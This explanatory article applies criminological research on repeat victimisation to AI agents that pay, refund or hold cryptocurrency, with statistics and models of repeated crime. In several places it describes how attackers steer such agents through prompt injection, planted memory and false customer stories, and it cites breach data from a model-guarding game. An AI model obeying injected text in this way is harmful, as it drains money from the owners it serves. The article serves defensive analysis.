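# Repeat targeting of AI agents that spend money or hold assets

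## Agents that handle money, and the finding that crime repeats

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by paying a merchant, refunding a customer or signing a transfer of cryptocurrency. Someone who gets such an agent to act against its owner's interest can take money without breaking in or stealing a password. Repeat targeting means that the same person tries again, or others do, because the first attempt worked. The pattern is well established for people, homes and shops. Criminologists have found since the 1970s that victims of one crime are more likely than others to suffer another, usually soon. The evidence for AI agents is much thinner, and a good part of the case that they face the same risk rests on analogy with these findings.

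### Three kinds of agent

Purchasing agents buy things for a user. On 13 November 2026, for example, OpenAI launched a payment service for such agents, available to some of its paying subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details, requires a security check for every purchase and keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

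An attacker who controls what a purchasing agent reads can steer it to a fake shop, an inflated price or worse terms. If the agent holds card numbers or passwords, the attacker can steal those too. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists this route to direct financial loss among the dangers of a compromised agent. In September, a group of banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

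Card payments are probably the easiest of these losses to undo, since card companies already have procedures for disputed charges. But those procedures depend largely on whether the customer authorised the payment, and a customer who gives an agent a card has, in some sense, authorised whatever it buys. The head of a security company interviewed in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* says banks tend to see it that way, and the article names American Express as the only card provider that covers an agent's mistaken purchases. A bank may also see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed, according to PYMNTS's report from a banking conference, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that no rule yet decides whether the user, the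 model's provider, the merchant or the payment company bears the loss when an agent spends within its limit but against its user's wishes. The gap is real, though Wagman founded an AI company and has an interest in the question.

Customer service agents handle customers' requests on behalf of a business. An attacker may seek a refund for goods they keep, a credit, a discount, or a change to somebody else's account. The business initially bears the loss. It can cancel unspent store credit, but once it has refunded a card or bank account, it must recover the money from a person who may have given a false name, and few businesses will bother for a small sum.

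The third kind of agent controls a crypto wallet. It can use the wallet's private key, the secret number that authorises transfers, either directly or through a signing service. An attacker can steal as much as the agent is permitted to send, which may be the whole balance. There is no bank to refund the transfer, and the sender cannot reverse it once the network has confirmed it. Recovery then depends on the recipient returning the funds, or on an exchange or token issuer being able and willing to freeze them. The thefts involving the chatbot Grok and the crypto agent Bankr were of this kind.

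Whether a transaction can be reversed affects the risk of repeat theft as well as the size of the loss. A thief who keeps the money has a reason to return, but having to give it back shows the thief that the target is unprofitable.

### How an agent comes to yield

An agent yields when an attacker gets it to give up something of value that its owner would have refused to give. The attacker targets a deployment, which is one agent as one operator runs it. For example, a shop's refund agent runs on an AI company's model, which thousands of other shops may also use. The shop writes the instructions, which might allow refunds below $50 without a human's approval. Tools connect the model to the order database and the payment system, and permissions limit what those tools can do, regardless of the model's output. Many deployments also have persistent memory, records that the agent stores and reads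 again in later sessions. Memory can carry an attack into those later sessions. *Bad Memory* (2026) tests this by trying the same planted text again after an ordinary session in between.

Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that this works because applications are built so that the developer's instructions and untrusted input both reach the model as text, which lets the input override the instructions. The attacker may type the text into the conversation, or may leave it in a web page or document that the agent will read while working, without ever talking to the agent.

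An attacker can persuade an agent without hidden instructions by lying about matters the agent normally handles, such as claiming that a parcel never came, that a manager already agreed, or that a refund is urgent. The method would be familiar to a human clerk. An agent told to refund customers whose parcels did not arrive may follow its instructions perfectly and still pay because it believed a false story. An operator cannot simply block text from strangers, because the agent's job is to read product pages and listen to customers.

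### What criminologists count

Repeat victimisation occurs when the same person or place suffers more than one incident over a specified period, according to the official definition given in *Repeat Victimisation* (Pease, 1998), a review for the British Home Office. Whether a victim counts as a repeat victim therefore depends on the period chosen. A shop that loses money to crime in January and again in November is a repeat victim if the period is a year, but not if it is six months.

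A near repeat is an offence committed soon after another, against a nearby or similar target. Researchers mostly used the term for burglaries of neighbouring houses, but Farrell and Pease (2017), in *Preventing repeat and near repeat crime concentrations*, extend it to targets that are similar in other ways. In one of their hypothetical examples, an online scammer goes back to the people who paid and also looks for new victims with similar profiles. Pease earlier called the idea "virtual repeats", and illustrates it with a burglar who pointed out that one company built all its new petrol stations to the same floor plan, so after burgling one he knew his way around the rest. The petrol stations are a close analogy for many businesses running the same model with similar instructions.

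Three measures keep the counting straight, and Farrell and Pease (1993), in *Once Bitten, Twice Bitten*, define them compactly. Prevalence is victims per head of the population at risk. Incidence is crimes per head. Concentration is crimes per victim. It follows that

incidence = prevalence × concentration.

Suppose 100 shops each run a refund agent, and in one year attackers succeed 20 times, always against the same 5 shops. Prevalence is 5%, incidence is 0.2 thefts per shop, and concentration is 4. If the 20 thefts were instead spread across 20 different shops, incidence would still be 0.2, but prevalence would be 20% and concentration would be 1. Both groups have the same total number of thefts, but if every shop became completely safe after its first loss, the first group would avoid 15 of them and the second would avoid none.

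People do mistake the number of crimes for the number of victims. Farrell and Pease describe a leading politician who heard that England and Wales had fifteen million crimes a year and spoke of fifteen million victims. That would be true only if concentration were exactly 1, which it rarely is. In American figures they quoted in 2017, 8.5 people in 100 suffered an assault in a year, but there were 37.4 assaults per 100 people, or 4.4 per victim. About 77% of those assaults were on someone who had already been assaulted that year.

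### How concentrated, and how soon

The best-known figures come from the British Crime Survey, which asks a sample of people in England and Wales what crimes they have suffered in roughly the past year, whether or not they told the police. Pease averages four rounds of it, covering 1982 to 1992. For property offences other than vehicle crime the distribution looks like this:

| Offences suffered | Share of respondents | Share of all offences |
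|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0% |
| One | 10% | 32% |
| Two | 3% | 17% |
| Three | 1% | 10% |
| Four or more | 2% | 41% |

The bottom row of the table shows that 2% of respondents suffered 41% of the property offences. Some clustering would appear even if crime struck at random, but far less than this. The table implies about 31 offences per 100 respondents. If those had fallen independently and with equal chance on everyone, roughly 3 people in 10,000 would have suffered four or more, compared with 2 in 100 in the survey.

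Crime against businesses is even more concentrated. In the Home Office's survey of commercial premises, which asked about crime in 1993, 3% of retail premises suffered 59% of the crimes against retailers, and 8% of manufacturing premises suffered 63% of the crimes against manufacturers. Pease also reports a smaller study of businesses in Leicester, where 17% of the firms suffered 83% of the fraud, a crime closer to deceiving an agent.

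Pease warns readers not to "get hung up on the precise numbers", because they depend on counting conventions and vary by place and time. For instance, property crime and violence each look more concentrated when counted separately than when combined, because the people who suffer most of the property crime are not always those who suffer most of the violence. A survey that covers one year also understates repetition, because some series of crimes start before that year or continue after it.

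The retail figure also has to be read with store size in mind. The 3% of premises with the most crime each reported 300 or more crimes in the year. A large store with thousands of customers a day will have several thefts a day, and Pease suggests thinking of such offences as a rate. A busy store can report the most crimes without being an easier target, per customer, than the newsagent next door. Similarly, an agent that handles a million conversations a month will probably give in to attackers more often than one that handles a thousand, so the raw count is weak evidence of which one attackers prefer.

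Repeats also tend to come quickly. The study that established this used police records of burglary in Saskatoon, Canada. According to Farrell and Pease, a repeat burglary was over twelve times as likely as expected within one month of the first, and half of that month's repeats came within seven days. At six months, the risk was less than twice the expected rate. In their 1993 review, Farrell and Pease found the same early peak in every study they covered, including studies of crime against schools, racial attacks and domestic violence.

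The risk of burglary can rise many times over and still be low. Farrell and Pease consider a town where burglars enter 6% of homes in a year, or 0.5% in a month. Even at ten times the normal risk, only 5% of burgled homes would be burgled again within a month, which partly explains why police officers overlooked the pattern for so long.

Lasting weaknesses of the target ("flag") and effects of the first crime itself ("boost") can both produce these figures, so we can't tell from them why victims are targeted again.

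### What carries over to agents

Criminologists have begun to write about AI agents, mostly as possible offenders. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, proposes that criminologists study AI agents that interact with one another, and asks whether theories of human crime are enough to explain their behaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, responded to that proposal by applying criminological theories to 18 incidents in which agents broke rules during training, testing or ordinary tasks. In repeat victimisation, the agent is instead the target, and a person or company behind it is the victim who loses the money.

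Applying the finding to AI agents assumes that an attacker who returns meets the same target. That may not be true, because an agent can change more easily than a house. Its operator can swap the model, rewrite the instructions and cut the permissions in an afternoon. One of the key reasons Pease gives for repeats is that the offender finds the situation unchanged on the second visit, and this could be more or less likely with agents than with houses. An operator can repair a deployment faster than a landlord can fit a new door, but only if somebody knows about the loss. Pease names fraud as a crime that victims may fail to detect, and a refund paid on a plausible lie looks like any other refund.

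The analogy also requires attackers to remember their targets or talk to each other, as burglars do. An automated attacker that tries thousands of agents might keep a perfect list of those that paid, or no list at all. Since an attempt takes almost no resources, nearly every agent will face repeated attempts, so it is more useful to count the times an agent yielded.

No published study appears to have made that count for agents that hold real money. The data it would need are scarce even in ordinary computer security. According to *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026), published catalogues of attack patterns leave out the timing and repetition of steps.

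The closest thing to a measurement comes from Tensor Trust, a game whose players guarded virtual bank accounts with written instructions to a language model and tried to talk their way into one another's accounts. Chen and colleagues counted 12,531 breaches of 3,316 accounts between July 2023 and February 2024, or about 3.8 per breached account. Criminologists would call this concentration, and the count is probably low, because a second success with a near-copy of the same attack text did not count as a new breach. Chen and colleagues also looked at cases where someone retried a family of attack that had already broken the same account. In cases where the owner later changed the defence, these repeat attacks succeeded 52% of the time before the change, compared with 25% for the same families on other players' accounts over the same intervals. Where the owner changed nothing, repeat attacks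 succeeded 55% of the time.

So a defence that had failed once was about twice as likely as others to fail against the same kind of attack. This is the best evidence there is that a past breach of a model-guarded account predicts another, but the models date from 2023, the money was not real, and attacking was the point of the game. The study also did not compare how often attackers chose accounts that had just been breached with how often they chose the rest, which a repeat rate in Pease's sense would require.

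A second measurement involves real attackers but no money. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, put four decoy servers on the internet that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. Over 84 days they logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses, and 65.72% of the pairings of an address with a decoy involved more than one visit. This percentage is a poor measure of repeat targeting because they counted each new request as a return, so a scanner that sent three requests in a row and never came back would count as a returning visitor. Most of the traffic was automated scanning, and the typical gap between requests was a few minutes.

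## Why a first offence predicts a second

Suppose a thief tricks a shop's refund agent in March, and the shop loses money the same way in April. The agent's instructions may have been careless all along, and two strangers found the same weakness independently. Or the March thief may have come back, or told a friend, because the trick had worked. Criminologists call the first explanation a flag account, because the first offence only flags a risk that was already there. They call the second a boost account, because the first offence itself makes another more likely. The statistical terms are "risk heterogeneity" for flag and "event dependence" for boost.

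To tell boost from lasting risk, we would have to know whether the April theft would have been just as likely without the March one. This is harder when the same offender returns, because returning offenders often exploit something that was there from the start, such as a weak back door. That still counts as boost if they learned about the door by breaking in. Both can also affect the same victim. Farrell, Tseloni and colleagues give the example of abuse in *Victim Careers and "Career Victims"*. An abuser who goes unpunished learns to repeat the abuse, which is boost, but if the victim is abused in several relationships, there is probably some lasting risk as well.

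### Offenders' reasons for going back

Some criminologists dismissed boost as far-fetched around 1980. Pease thinks the field came to accept it after studying domestic violence, embezzlement and bullying, where one offence clearly affects the next.

The most direct evidence comes from asking offenders. Pease describes Ericsson's interviews with 21 convicted burglars in an English prison. Of these, 76% had gone back to some houses and burgled them between two and five times. In a larger study, Ashton and colleagues asked 186 people with burglary convictions whether they had ever repeated a crime against the same target. Eighty-six said they had, and 57 had burgled the same place again.

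Offenders who returned to a target did so for practical reasons. They knew the layout and could get out faster, and they had since found a buyer for things they had seen on the first visit. Some waited a few weeks for the victim to replace the stolen goods, and others went back with keys they had found inside. One armed robber in a study by Gill and Pease said, "It was so easy I went back ten days later", and 19% of the robbers in that study had returned to a target.

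Farrell, Phillips and Pease (1995), in *Like Taking Candy*, argue that going back to the same target is often a rational choice. In a passage Pease quotes, they imagine a burglar on an unfamiliar street who can only guess from outside which houses are suitable. After a successful burglary, the burglar knows that house is suitable, and burgling it again takes the least effort.

If a thief expects one in ten untried refund agents to pay out $40, each attempt is worth $4 on average. If an agent that has already paid will pay again half the time, going back to it is worth $20. This difference matters less to a thief who can try every agent at almost no cost and doesn't have to choose between them. The weakest agents would then lose the most money simply because they are weak, which is a flag explanation.

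Farrell and colleagues also compared crimes ranging from child abuse to credit card fraud to find what makes repetition likely. They point to first offences that nobody reports to the authorities, and to victims' responses that leave the offender little risk of detection. Both apply when a shop refunds a convincing liar and never questions the refund.

An offender's return is not always evidence of boost, though. One burglar in the Ashton study broke into his father's business three nights in a row because of a grudge he had before the first night. A thief may rob the same shop twice because it is the nearest one. Prison interviews will also overstate how often burglars go back if doing so makes arrest more likely.

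### How often the same person returns

The British Crime Survey asks people who have suffered several crimes of one type whether the incidents were very similar and probably committed by the same people. By Pease's rough average, victims said yes for about 75% of repeated crimes, and for 76% of repeated burglaries. Most burglary victims never see the burglar, so their answers are partly guesswork.

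Everson and Pease, in *Crime Against the Same Person and Place*, used police records from West Yorkshire instead. For their larger sample, they took a group of known offenders, listed 47 places these offenders had attacked, and looked up every recorded offence there. The police had solved 174 of the 428 offences and attributed 139 of those 174, or 80%, to offenders in the sample.

That share is somewhat inflated, because a place was on the list only if one of these offenders had attacked it. Leaving out one offence per place reduces the share to 72%. The unsolved offences are a bigger problem, because the sampled offenders were responsible for 32% of all the offences if they committed none of the unsolved ones, and 92% if they committed all of them. Everson and Pease accept that solved crimes may not be representative, and propose that detectives put extra effort into a sample of first and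 repeat offences to find out.

The researchers also studied burglars who get into homes by posing as officials, a crime closer to deceiving an agent. The victim sees the burglar's face and might recognise it later, but six of the eight burglars whose records allowed a check had returned to at least one address. Someone who returns to deceive a refund agent is less likely to be recognised if the agent has no record of past customers.

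The evidence on tips between offenders is mixed. Pease reports that almost half of the burglars Bennett interviewed had burgled a home because another offender told them about it. But when Everson and Pease searched the records of ten offenders and six known associates, covering more than 850 crimes, they found only one target that an offender and an associate had attacked separately. They counted people as associates only if the police had dealt with them jointly for a crime, so they would have missed most tips between friends.

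### Repeats without any learning

The flag explanation works even if offenders remember nothing and never communicate. In a model of 1,000 shops with refund agents, each shop has its own fixed rate of theft. Most are nearly safe, and a few lose money often. A gamma distribution is a standard way to describe such uneven rates. It has two parameters, a shape k and a rate r, and a smaller k means more inequality between shops. With k = 0.25 and r = 2.5, the mean is k/r = 0.1 thefts per shop a month, but half of the shops average less than one theft every four years.

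Now suppose that thefts happen at random, at each shop's own rate, and that we watch for one month. If a shop suffers n thefts in that month, our best estimate of its rate becomes

expected rate = (k + n) / (r + 1).

The expected rate is 1.25/3.5, or 0.357 thefts a month, for a shop with one theft, and 0.25/3.5, or 0.071, for a shop with none. The first rate is five times the second, although no thief has learned anything and no theft has caused another. The rates differ because a shop that has had a theft is more likely to be the kind that has thefts often.

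About 81 of the 1,000 shops would lose money in the first month, and those 81 would suffer about a third of the thefts in the second. The expected rate for a shop with one theft is (k + 1)/k times the rate for a shop with none, so the ratio depends only on how unequal the shops are. With k = 1, it would be only 2.

Nobody has measured k for AI agents, but such a small value is realistic for ordinary crime. The British Crime Survey's figures for property offences over a year fit a gamma distribution with k of about 0.17. That distribution predicts that 9% of people suffer one offence, 3% two, 2% three and 2% four or more. The survey found 10%, 3%, 1% and 2%. Lasting differences between people are therefore enough to explain how concentrated crime is. But a boost can produce similar counts, so the fit does not prove that flag is the right explanation.

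### When one offence leads to another

The usual mathematical model of boost is the self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process. Reinhart (2018), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, describes its use for earthquakes and their aftershocks, infectious disease and crime. In a simple version, the rate of offences against one target at time t is

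rate(t) = m + Σ a·exp(−b(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier offences, at times tᵢ. The background rate m stays constant. Each offence immediately adds a to the rate, and this extra risk then fades at a speed set by b.

If a = 1.2 and b = 2, with time in months, the extra risk halves about every 10 days. Over all future time it totals a/b = 0.6. This total is the follow-on rate, the average number of further offences that one offence directly causes. About 86% of these happen within a month of the first offence.

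Each of those offences can cause others in turn. One initial offence leads to 0.6 more on average, which lead to 0.36 more, and so on. The whole series averages 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 offences, including the first. This formula works only if the follow-on rate is below 1. The average rises quickly as the rate approaches 1, reaching 5 at a rate of 0.8.

If the background rate is 0.04 offences a month, the average target suffers 0.1 a month, the same as in the gamma example. But here all targets start out equally weak, and 60% of the offences happen only because of an earlier one.

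### Why a falling risk curve is not enough

Repeats tend to come soon after the first offence, and either boost or flag could explain this. Under boost, a burglar who plans to return has reasons to do so within weeks. Flag also makes the risk appear to fall over time. In the gamma example, a shop's expected rate is (k + 1)/(r + t) when t months have passed since a theft without another. The table compares this with the boost example, for a target with no other recent offences.

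| Months since the offence, with no repeat | Expected rate per month, flag only | Expected rate per month, boost only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

In the flag column, each shop's risk stays constant. The shops with high rates soon suffer a second theft, so the shops that remain without one are safer on average.

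The boost column falls faster, but a different spread of fixed rates can match it exactly. Suppose 98.6% of shops have a rate of 0.04 thefts a month, and the other 1.4% have rates of 2.04, 4.04 or more, in the right proportions. Then 45% of all thefts happen in that 1.4%, and the waiting time from one theft to the next has the same distribution as in the boost example. We could not tell which explanation was true from these waiting times alone, however many we collected.

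Longer histories help distinguish fixed rates from boost. With fixed rates, the same 1.4% of shops would keep losing money at least 24 times a year, whereas under boost a series ends after 2.5 thefts on average. Another test uses only shops with exactly two thefts in a year. If rates are fixed, the two dates fall at random within the year, whatever the shop's rate, so only 16% of the pairs should be less than a month apart. A much higher share would mean that something temporarily raised the risk.

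Morgan, in *Repeat Burglary in a Perth Suburb*, found both patterns in five years of police records from an Australian suburb with about 1,000 dwellings. Across the whole suburb, a burgled home's risk of another burglary kept falling for about two and a half years, much longer than returning burglars would explain. Morgan attributes this at least partly to combining an older area with a newer one. The older area had 3.2 times the burglary rate, so its homes tended to be burgled again sooner and drop out of the count.

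In the newer, safer area, the risk was very high for 28 days after a burglary and then low, which suggests boost. The older area had no such peak, but its homes faced a higher risk than those in the newer area for almost all of the following year, which flag explains better. However, many of the quick repeats in the newer area were at addresses with several flats, and the police had not always recorded which flat the burglar entered, so some may have been burglaries of a neighbour.

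The risk can also change over time for reasons unrelated to any particular victim. The suburb had 25 burglaries in one month, compared with an average of 6.5, and Morgan thinks an active offender or group was responsible. During a wave like this, the same home can be burgled twice in a short time even if the second burglar knows nothing of the first.

### Attempts to separate flag and boost

One approach is to account for as many lasting differences between people as possible and see whether a past offence still predicts a future one. Tseloni and Pease (2003), in *Repeat Personal Victimization*, did this with the 1994 American crime survey, which interviewed the same people several times. People's characteristics, households and lifestyles explained part of the repetition. Members of the same household also had similar experiences of crime, which suggested that they shared risks the survey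 had not measured. After allowing for these shared risks as well, an earlier offence still predicted a later one, and Tseloni and Pease attribute the remainder to boost. However, this method can mistake unmeasured differences for boost. If one person has a risky habit that the survey missed and the rest of the household does not share, its effect may be counted as boost.

Johnson (2008), in *Repeat burglary victimisation*, simulated burglaries of the 590,856 homes in the English county of Merseyside and compared them with the 50,691 burglaries police recorded there over four years. When the simulation only included differences in risk between homes, it roughly matched the concentration of burglary but not how quickly repeats followed, which it could reproduce only if each burglary also raised a home's risk of another.

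Johnson scored the simulations by adding up the squared differences from the real figures, so a lower score is better. The best simulation without boost scored 54,549. The worst with boost scored 29,223, and the best, which combined a boost that faded over time with differences in risk between areas, scored 6,725. Pitcher and Johnson (2011), in *Exploring Theories of Victimization Using a Mathematical Model of Burglary*, reached a similar conclusion using different simulations that also covered burglaries of neighbouring homes.

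These results are evidence against the flag models that Johnson tried, which based a home's risk on its area, type or security features. A small hidden group of very risky homes could still produce the same waiting times, as in the example above. This seems far-fetched for burglary, because some homes would have to be burgled dozens of times a year. It is more plausible for AI agents, because an attacker could take small refunds from a badly configured agent every day.

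A simpler test, which needs no estimate of anyone's risk, keeps the location of every crime but shuffles the dates at random. Places that are always risky stay risky after the shuffle, so if lasting risk explains everything, the real record should have no more pairs of crimes close in both place and time than the shuffled ones. In Dorset, England, burglaries and thefts from vehicles each had more such pairs than the shuffled records. The two kinds of crime also clustered largely independently of each other, so a temporary change that made every kind of theft easier is an unlikely cause. Among crimes the police solved, those closest in place and time were the most likely to have the same offender, as boost predicts.

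So burglary probably has some boost, but its size is difficult to estimate. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2018), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, fitted a self-exciting model to 2,892 burglaries in Pittsburgh. They estimated a follow-on rate of 0.76 when population density was the only lasting risk factor in the model. The estimate fell to 0.59 when they added others, such as home ownership and the age and race of residents. When they also let other thefts trigger burglaries, the follow-on rate from burglary to burglary fell to 0.45.

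They explain the first of these drops with simulations in which they knew the true values. When they left a risk factor out of the model, the estimated follow-on rate was 0.18 too high on average, and the boost seemed to fade more slowly than it did. They suspect their Pittsburgh estimates are still too high for the same reason. In the model, a burglary also cannot trigger another at the same recorded location, so even a correct estimate would measure spread to nearby places, not repeat burglaries of the same house.

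The opposite mistake is also possible. Reinhart and Greenhouse simulated crimes that triggered others nearby. When they analysed the simulated crimes without allowing for the triggering, a harmless feature of the surrounding area looked like a cause of crime.

An operator with only a few incidents will have an even harder time. *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), a paper about pain in sickle cell disease, finds that many pairs of a and b may fit the data almost equally well, provided their ratio is about the same. For example, a = 2.4 and b = 4 give the same follow-on rate of 0.6 as before, but the extra risk halves in 5 days instead of 10. The operator might get a rough idea of how many further thefts to expect, but not of how soon they will come.

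Newer methods address some of these problems. *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026) selects the lasting factors that matter while estimating how strong the boost is and how long it lasts. *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for detecting which sites affect one another when the background rate changes over time. This would be useful for agents, whose background risk may change whenever an operator updates the model or a new attack becomes known. Still, Reinhart and Greenhouse doubt that any single adjustment can make up for an unrecorded risk factor.

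### What each explanation means for prevention

Pease points out that police should pay attention to recent victims under either explanation, but that the right help depends on which one is true. He uses the analogy of a sports team that loses its first two matches. The team needs new players if it is simply bad, but if the first defeat destroyed its confidence, the coach should work on that instead.

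If flag explains most thefts from agents, operators should look for the lasting weakness and remove it, for example by rewriting the instructions or reducing what the agent may pay without approval. They should do the same for similar agents that have not lost money yet. Blocking the thief would achieve little, because the next one will probably have no connection to the first. Waiting would not help either, because the risk is long-term, as it was for homes in the older part of Morgan's suburb.

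If boost explains most repeat thefts, speed matters much more. With the values used above, about 63% of the further thefts that one theft directly causes are still to come after a week, but only 14% after a month. The operator should quickly change whatever the thief learned, try to recover the money and watch for the thief's return. Halving the follow-on rate from 0.6 to 0.3 would shorten the average series from 2.5 thefts to 1.4, which means 43% fewer thefts even if agents were still as easy to rob the first time.

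Everson and Pease also recommend putting more effort into catching people who return. In their records, the offenders who had committed the most crimes most often attacked the same target again. They therefore recommend hidden cameras and silent alarms for repeated crimes, ahead of measures that only keep the offender out.

Unlike a householder, the operator of an AI agent can measure its lasting weakness directly, by running a copy of the agent exactly as it was before the theft and trying many attacks on it. The repeat attacks in the Tensor Trust game were a rough version of this test. Such tests show only how easily attacks succeed. To find out whether a theft attracts more attackers, an operator needs records of who came back and when.

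## Repeat attacks in fraud, hacking and copied software

A burglar who returns to the same house saves the effort of finding another. Returning saves much less effort online because, as Moneva, Leukfeldt and colleagues point out in *Repeat victimization by website defacement* (2021), the next target is only a click away and a program can attack many at once. If saving effort were the only reason to return, repeat attacks should be much rarer online than on the street. Researchers have nevertheless found many in hacking and fraud, though the numbers vary enormously with who kept the records and what they counted as a second offence.

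### How concentrated online crime is

In 2004, Moitra and Konda published an early study of repeat hacking that covered attacks on 6,684 computer sites. A site is one organisation's connected computers in one place, and any further attack on it is a repeat. According to Farrell and Pease, 27% of the sites suffered at least three attacks, with an average of 12, and the ten worst-hit sites averaged 369 each. If the average of 12 refers to the sites with at least three attacks, those ten suffered about a sixth of the attacks on that group.

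The data probably came from CERT/CC, an American centre that collects reports of attacks on computers. Moitra, in *Analysis and Modelling of Cybercrime*, describes the centre's records for 1988 to 1995 and warns that victims of many attacks may be more likely to report them, which would exaggerate the concentration. A site could also be anything from a small office to a university with thousands of computers. However, according to *Windows of Vulnerability*, the centre combined reports into a single "incident" if they seemed related, usually because the attacker had used the same method or tools. A repeat attack by the same attacker might therefore not have been counted as one, which would understate the concentration.

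More recent figures come from the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), for which interviewers asked 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities about the previous 12 months. Among businesses that had suffered any cyber crime, the median number of crimes was 3 and the mean was 19, so a few businesses must have suffered a great many.

Most of those crimes were phishing, fraudulent messages that try to trick staff. The survey counts a phishing email as a crime if somebody engages with it, for example by opening an attachment, or if the sender aimed it at that particular organisation, even if nothing else happens. Without phishing, the estimate falls from 5.19 million crimes against 267,000 businesses to about 70,000 crimes against 38,000 businesses. The table compares these results with figures for individuals. Correia's *Patterns of online repeat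 victimisation and implications for crime prevention* takes those figures from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the successor to the British Crime Survey.

| Offence | Victims | Crimes per victim in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from the person | Individuals | 1.05 |
| Fraud | Individuals | 1.17 |
| Computer misuse, such as hacking | Individuals | 1.18 |
| Violence | Individuals | 1.55 |
| Cyber crime other than phishing | Businesses | about 1.8 |
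| Fraud made possible by a cyber breach | Businesses | about 3.0 |
| All cyber crime | Businesses | about 19 |

The figure of 3.0 is probably the most relevant to agents that handle money, because it counts completed frauds. But it is based on the 3% of businesses that had suffered such a fraud, and the published totals don't show how soon the frauds followed one another or whether the same people committed them. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary for businesses in Northern Ireland, reports that 29% of organisations with a breach faced attacks at least once a week. That figure is even less useful, because the survey's definition of a breach or attack includes failed attempts.

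Even this survey is too small to measure repeat ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Only about 3% of the 511 businesses with any cyber crime had suffered ransomware, or perhaps 15 respondents. Security companies run their own surveys, but there are good reasons to distrust them. If one reported that 80% of the firms that paid a ransom suffered another attack, that wouldn't show that paying attracts criminals unless the share was lower among firms that refused to pay. The second "attack" may also be a failed attempt, or the work of an intruder who never left the network. Security companies also sell protection, and Moitra complained in 2003 that they tended to exaggerate both the number of attacks and the damage in order to win business.

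A single campaign can also make up a large share of a small count. Security Intelligence, an IBM website, published a count of repeatedly attacked organisations that covered 176 incidents. One group claimed about 23% of those incidents. It repeatedly flooded American banks with traffic for almost two years, as a protest rather than for money.

### How soon repeats come, and in what form

In Moitra and Konda's data, a repeat attack was much more likely soon after the previous one, especially in the first week, and repeats were of the same type more often than expected by chance. This resembles the pattern in burglary, where lasting differences in risk between targets could also explain part of the early peak. The sites probably did differ in risk, since repeats came fastest at educational sites and slowest at commercial ones.

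Correia found a similar pattern in fraud and computer misuse, using 10,001 reports that individuals in three Welsh police areas made over the two years to September 2016. Correia used names, dates of birth and other details to link reports by the same person, and counted anyone with more than one report as a repeat victim. The 350 repeat victims were less than 4% of all victims but made 787 of the reports, or about 8%.

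These percentages are small, but far larger than chance would produce. If the reports had come at random from the roughly two million adults in the three areas, about 25 would have been from someone who had already made one, compared with 437 in Correia's data. Some of the difference must be due to some people being more willing than others to report a crime.

Half of the repeat reports came within 12 days of the previous one. Excluding the 122 that came on the same day, the median gap is 40 days. Correia concludes that help should reach victims within two weeks to a month.

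Police counting rules distort all of these figures. If a hacker gets into three of a person's accounts in one afternoon, the police record three crimes. If a person pays the same fraudster three times over a month and then reports it, the police usually record one. This may be why repeat victims made 15% of computer misuse reports but only 7% of fraud reports. An operator who applied the second rule to a refund agent would count several payments to the same fraudster as one attack, and so miss the most important repeats.

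Most victims also never go to the police. The national crime survey suggests that the police record only 8% of frauds and 2% of computer misuse offences, so someone who suffers two offences will rarely appear in the records twice. In the survey, 12% of fraud victims had suffered more than one fraud within a year.

Correia's clearest result is that repeat victims tended to suffer the same type of crime again. With crimes sorted into five broad categories, 291 of the 437 repeats, or two thirds, fell in the same category as the previous crime. Only about a quarter would have done so if the two crimes were unrelated. The same offender may have returned with the same trick, but someone who buys a lot from strangers online would also tend to suffer repeated shopping fraud.

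### Whether the same offender comes back

Neither of these datasets identifies the offenders, but Moneva and colleagues used one that does, at least by nickname. They studied website defacement, in which a hacker breaks into a site and replaces its content, often to show off. Defacers register their work in Zone-H, a public archive, which gave the researchers 9.1 million defacements of 8.6 million domains between January 2010 and April 2017. They counted a defacement as a repeat if its domain had already appeared in the data, and 5.6% of the defacements were repeats.

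This percentage is almost certainly too low, because Zone-H normally refuses to register the same site again within a year. The rule excludes repeats in the first weeks after an attack, when repeats of other crimes are most common. Many of the recorded repeats came shortly after the year was up, and Moneva and colleagues take this as a sign that many more happened during it. That is plausible, although a defacer who wants credit also has a reason to wait until Zone-H will accept the entry.

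The median gap fell from 527 days before the first repeat to 372 before the fifth, but this may reflect the limited period covered rather than repeats speeding up. The archive data cover only about 2,650 days, so the five gaps for a domain with five repeats can't average more than 530 days, however the risk changes.

Only 6.2% of repeats involved the same defacer attacking the same domain. For burglary, victims' guesses and solved crimes both suggested that the same offender was responsible for 75% to 80% of repeats. The one-year rule explains part of the difference, since many defacers will have lost interest or changed their nickname by then.

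Still, 6.2% is about ten times the rate at which defacers would have returned to their own targets if they had picked sites at random. Given the published distribution of defacements per person, two randomly chosen defacements would have the same author about 0.6% of the time. This could be boost, or each defacer may keep looking for the same kind of site.

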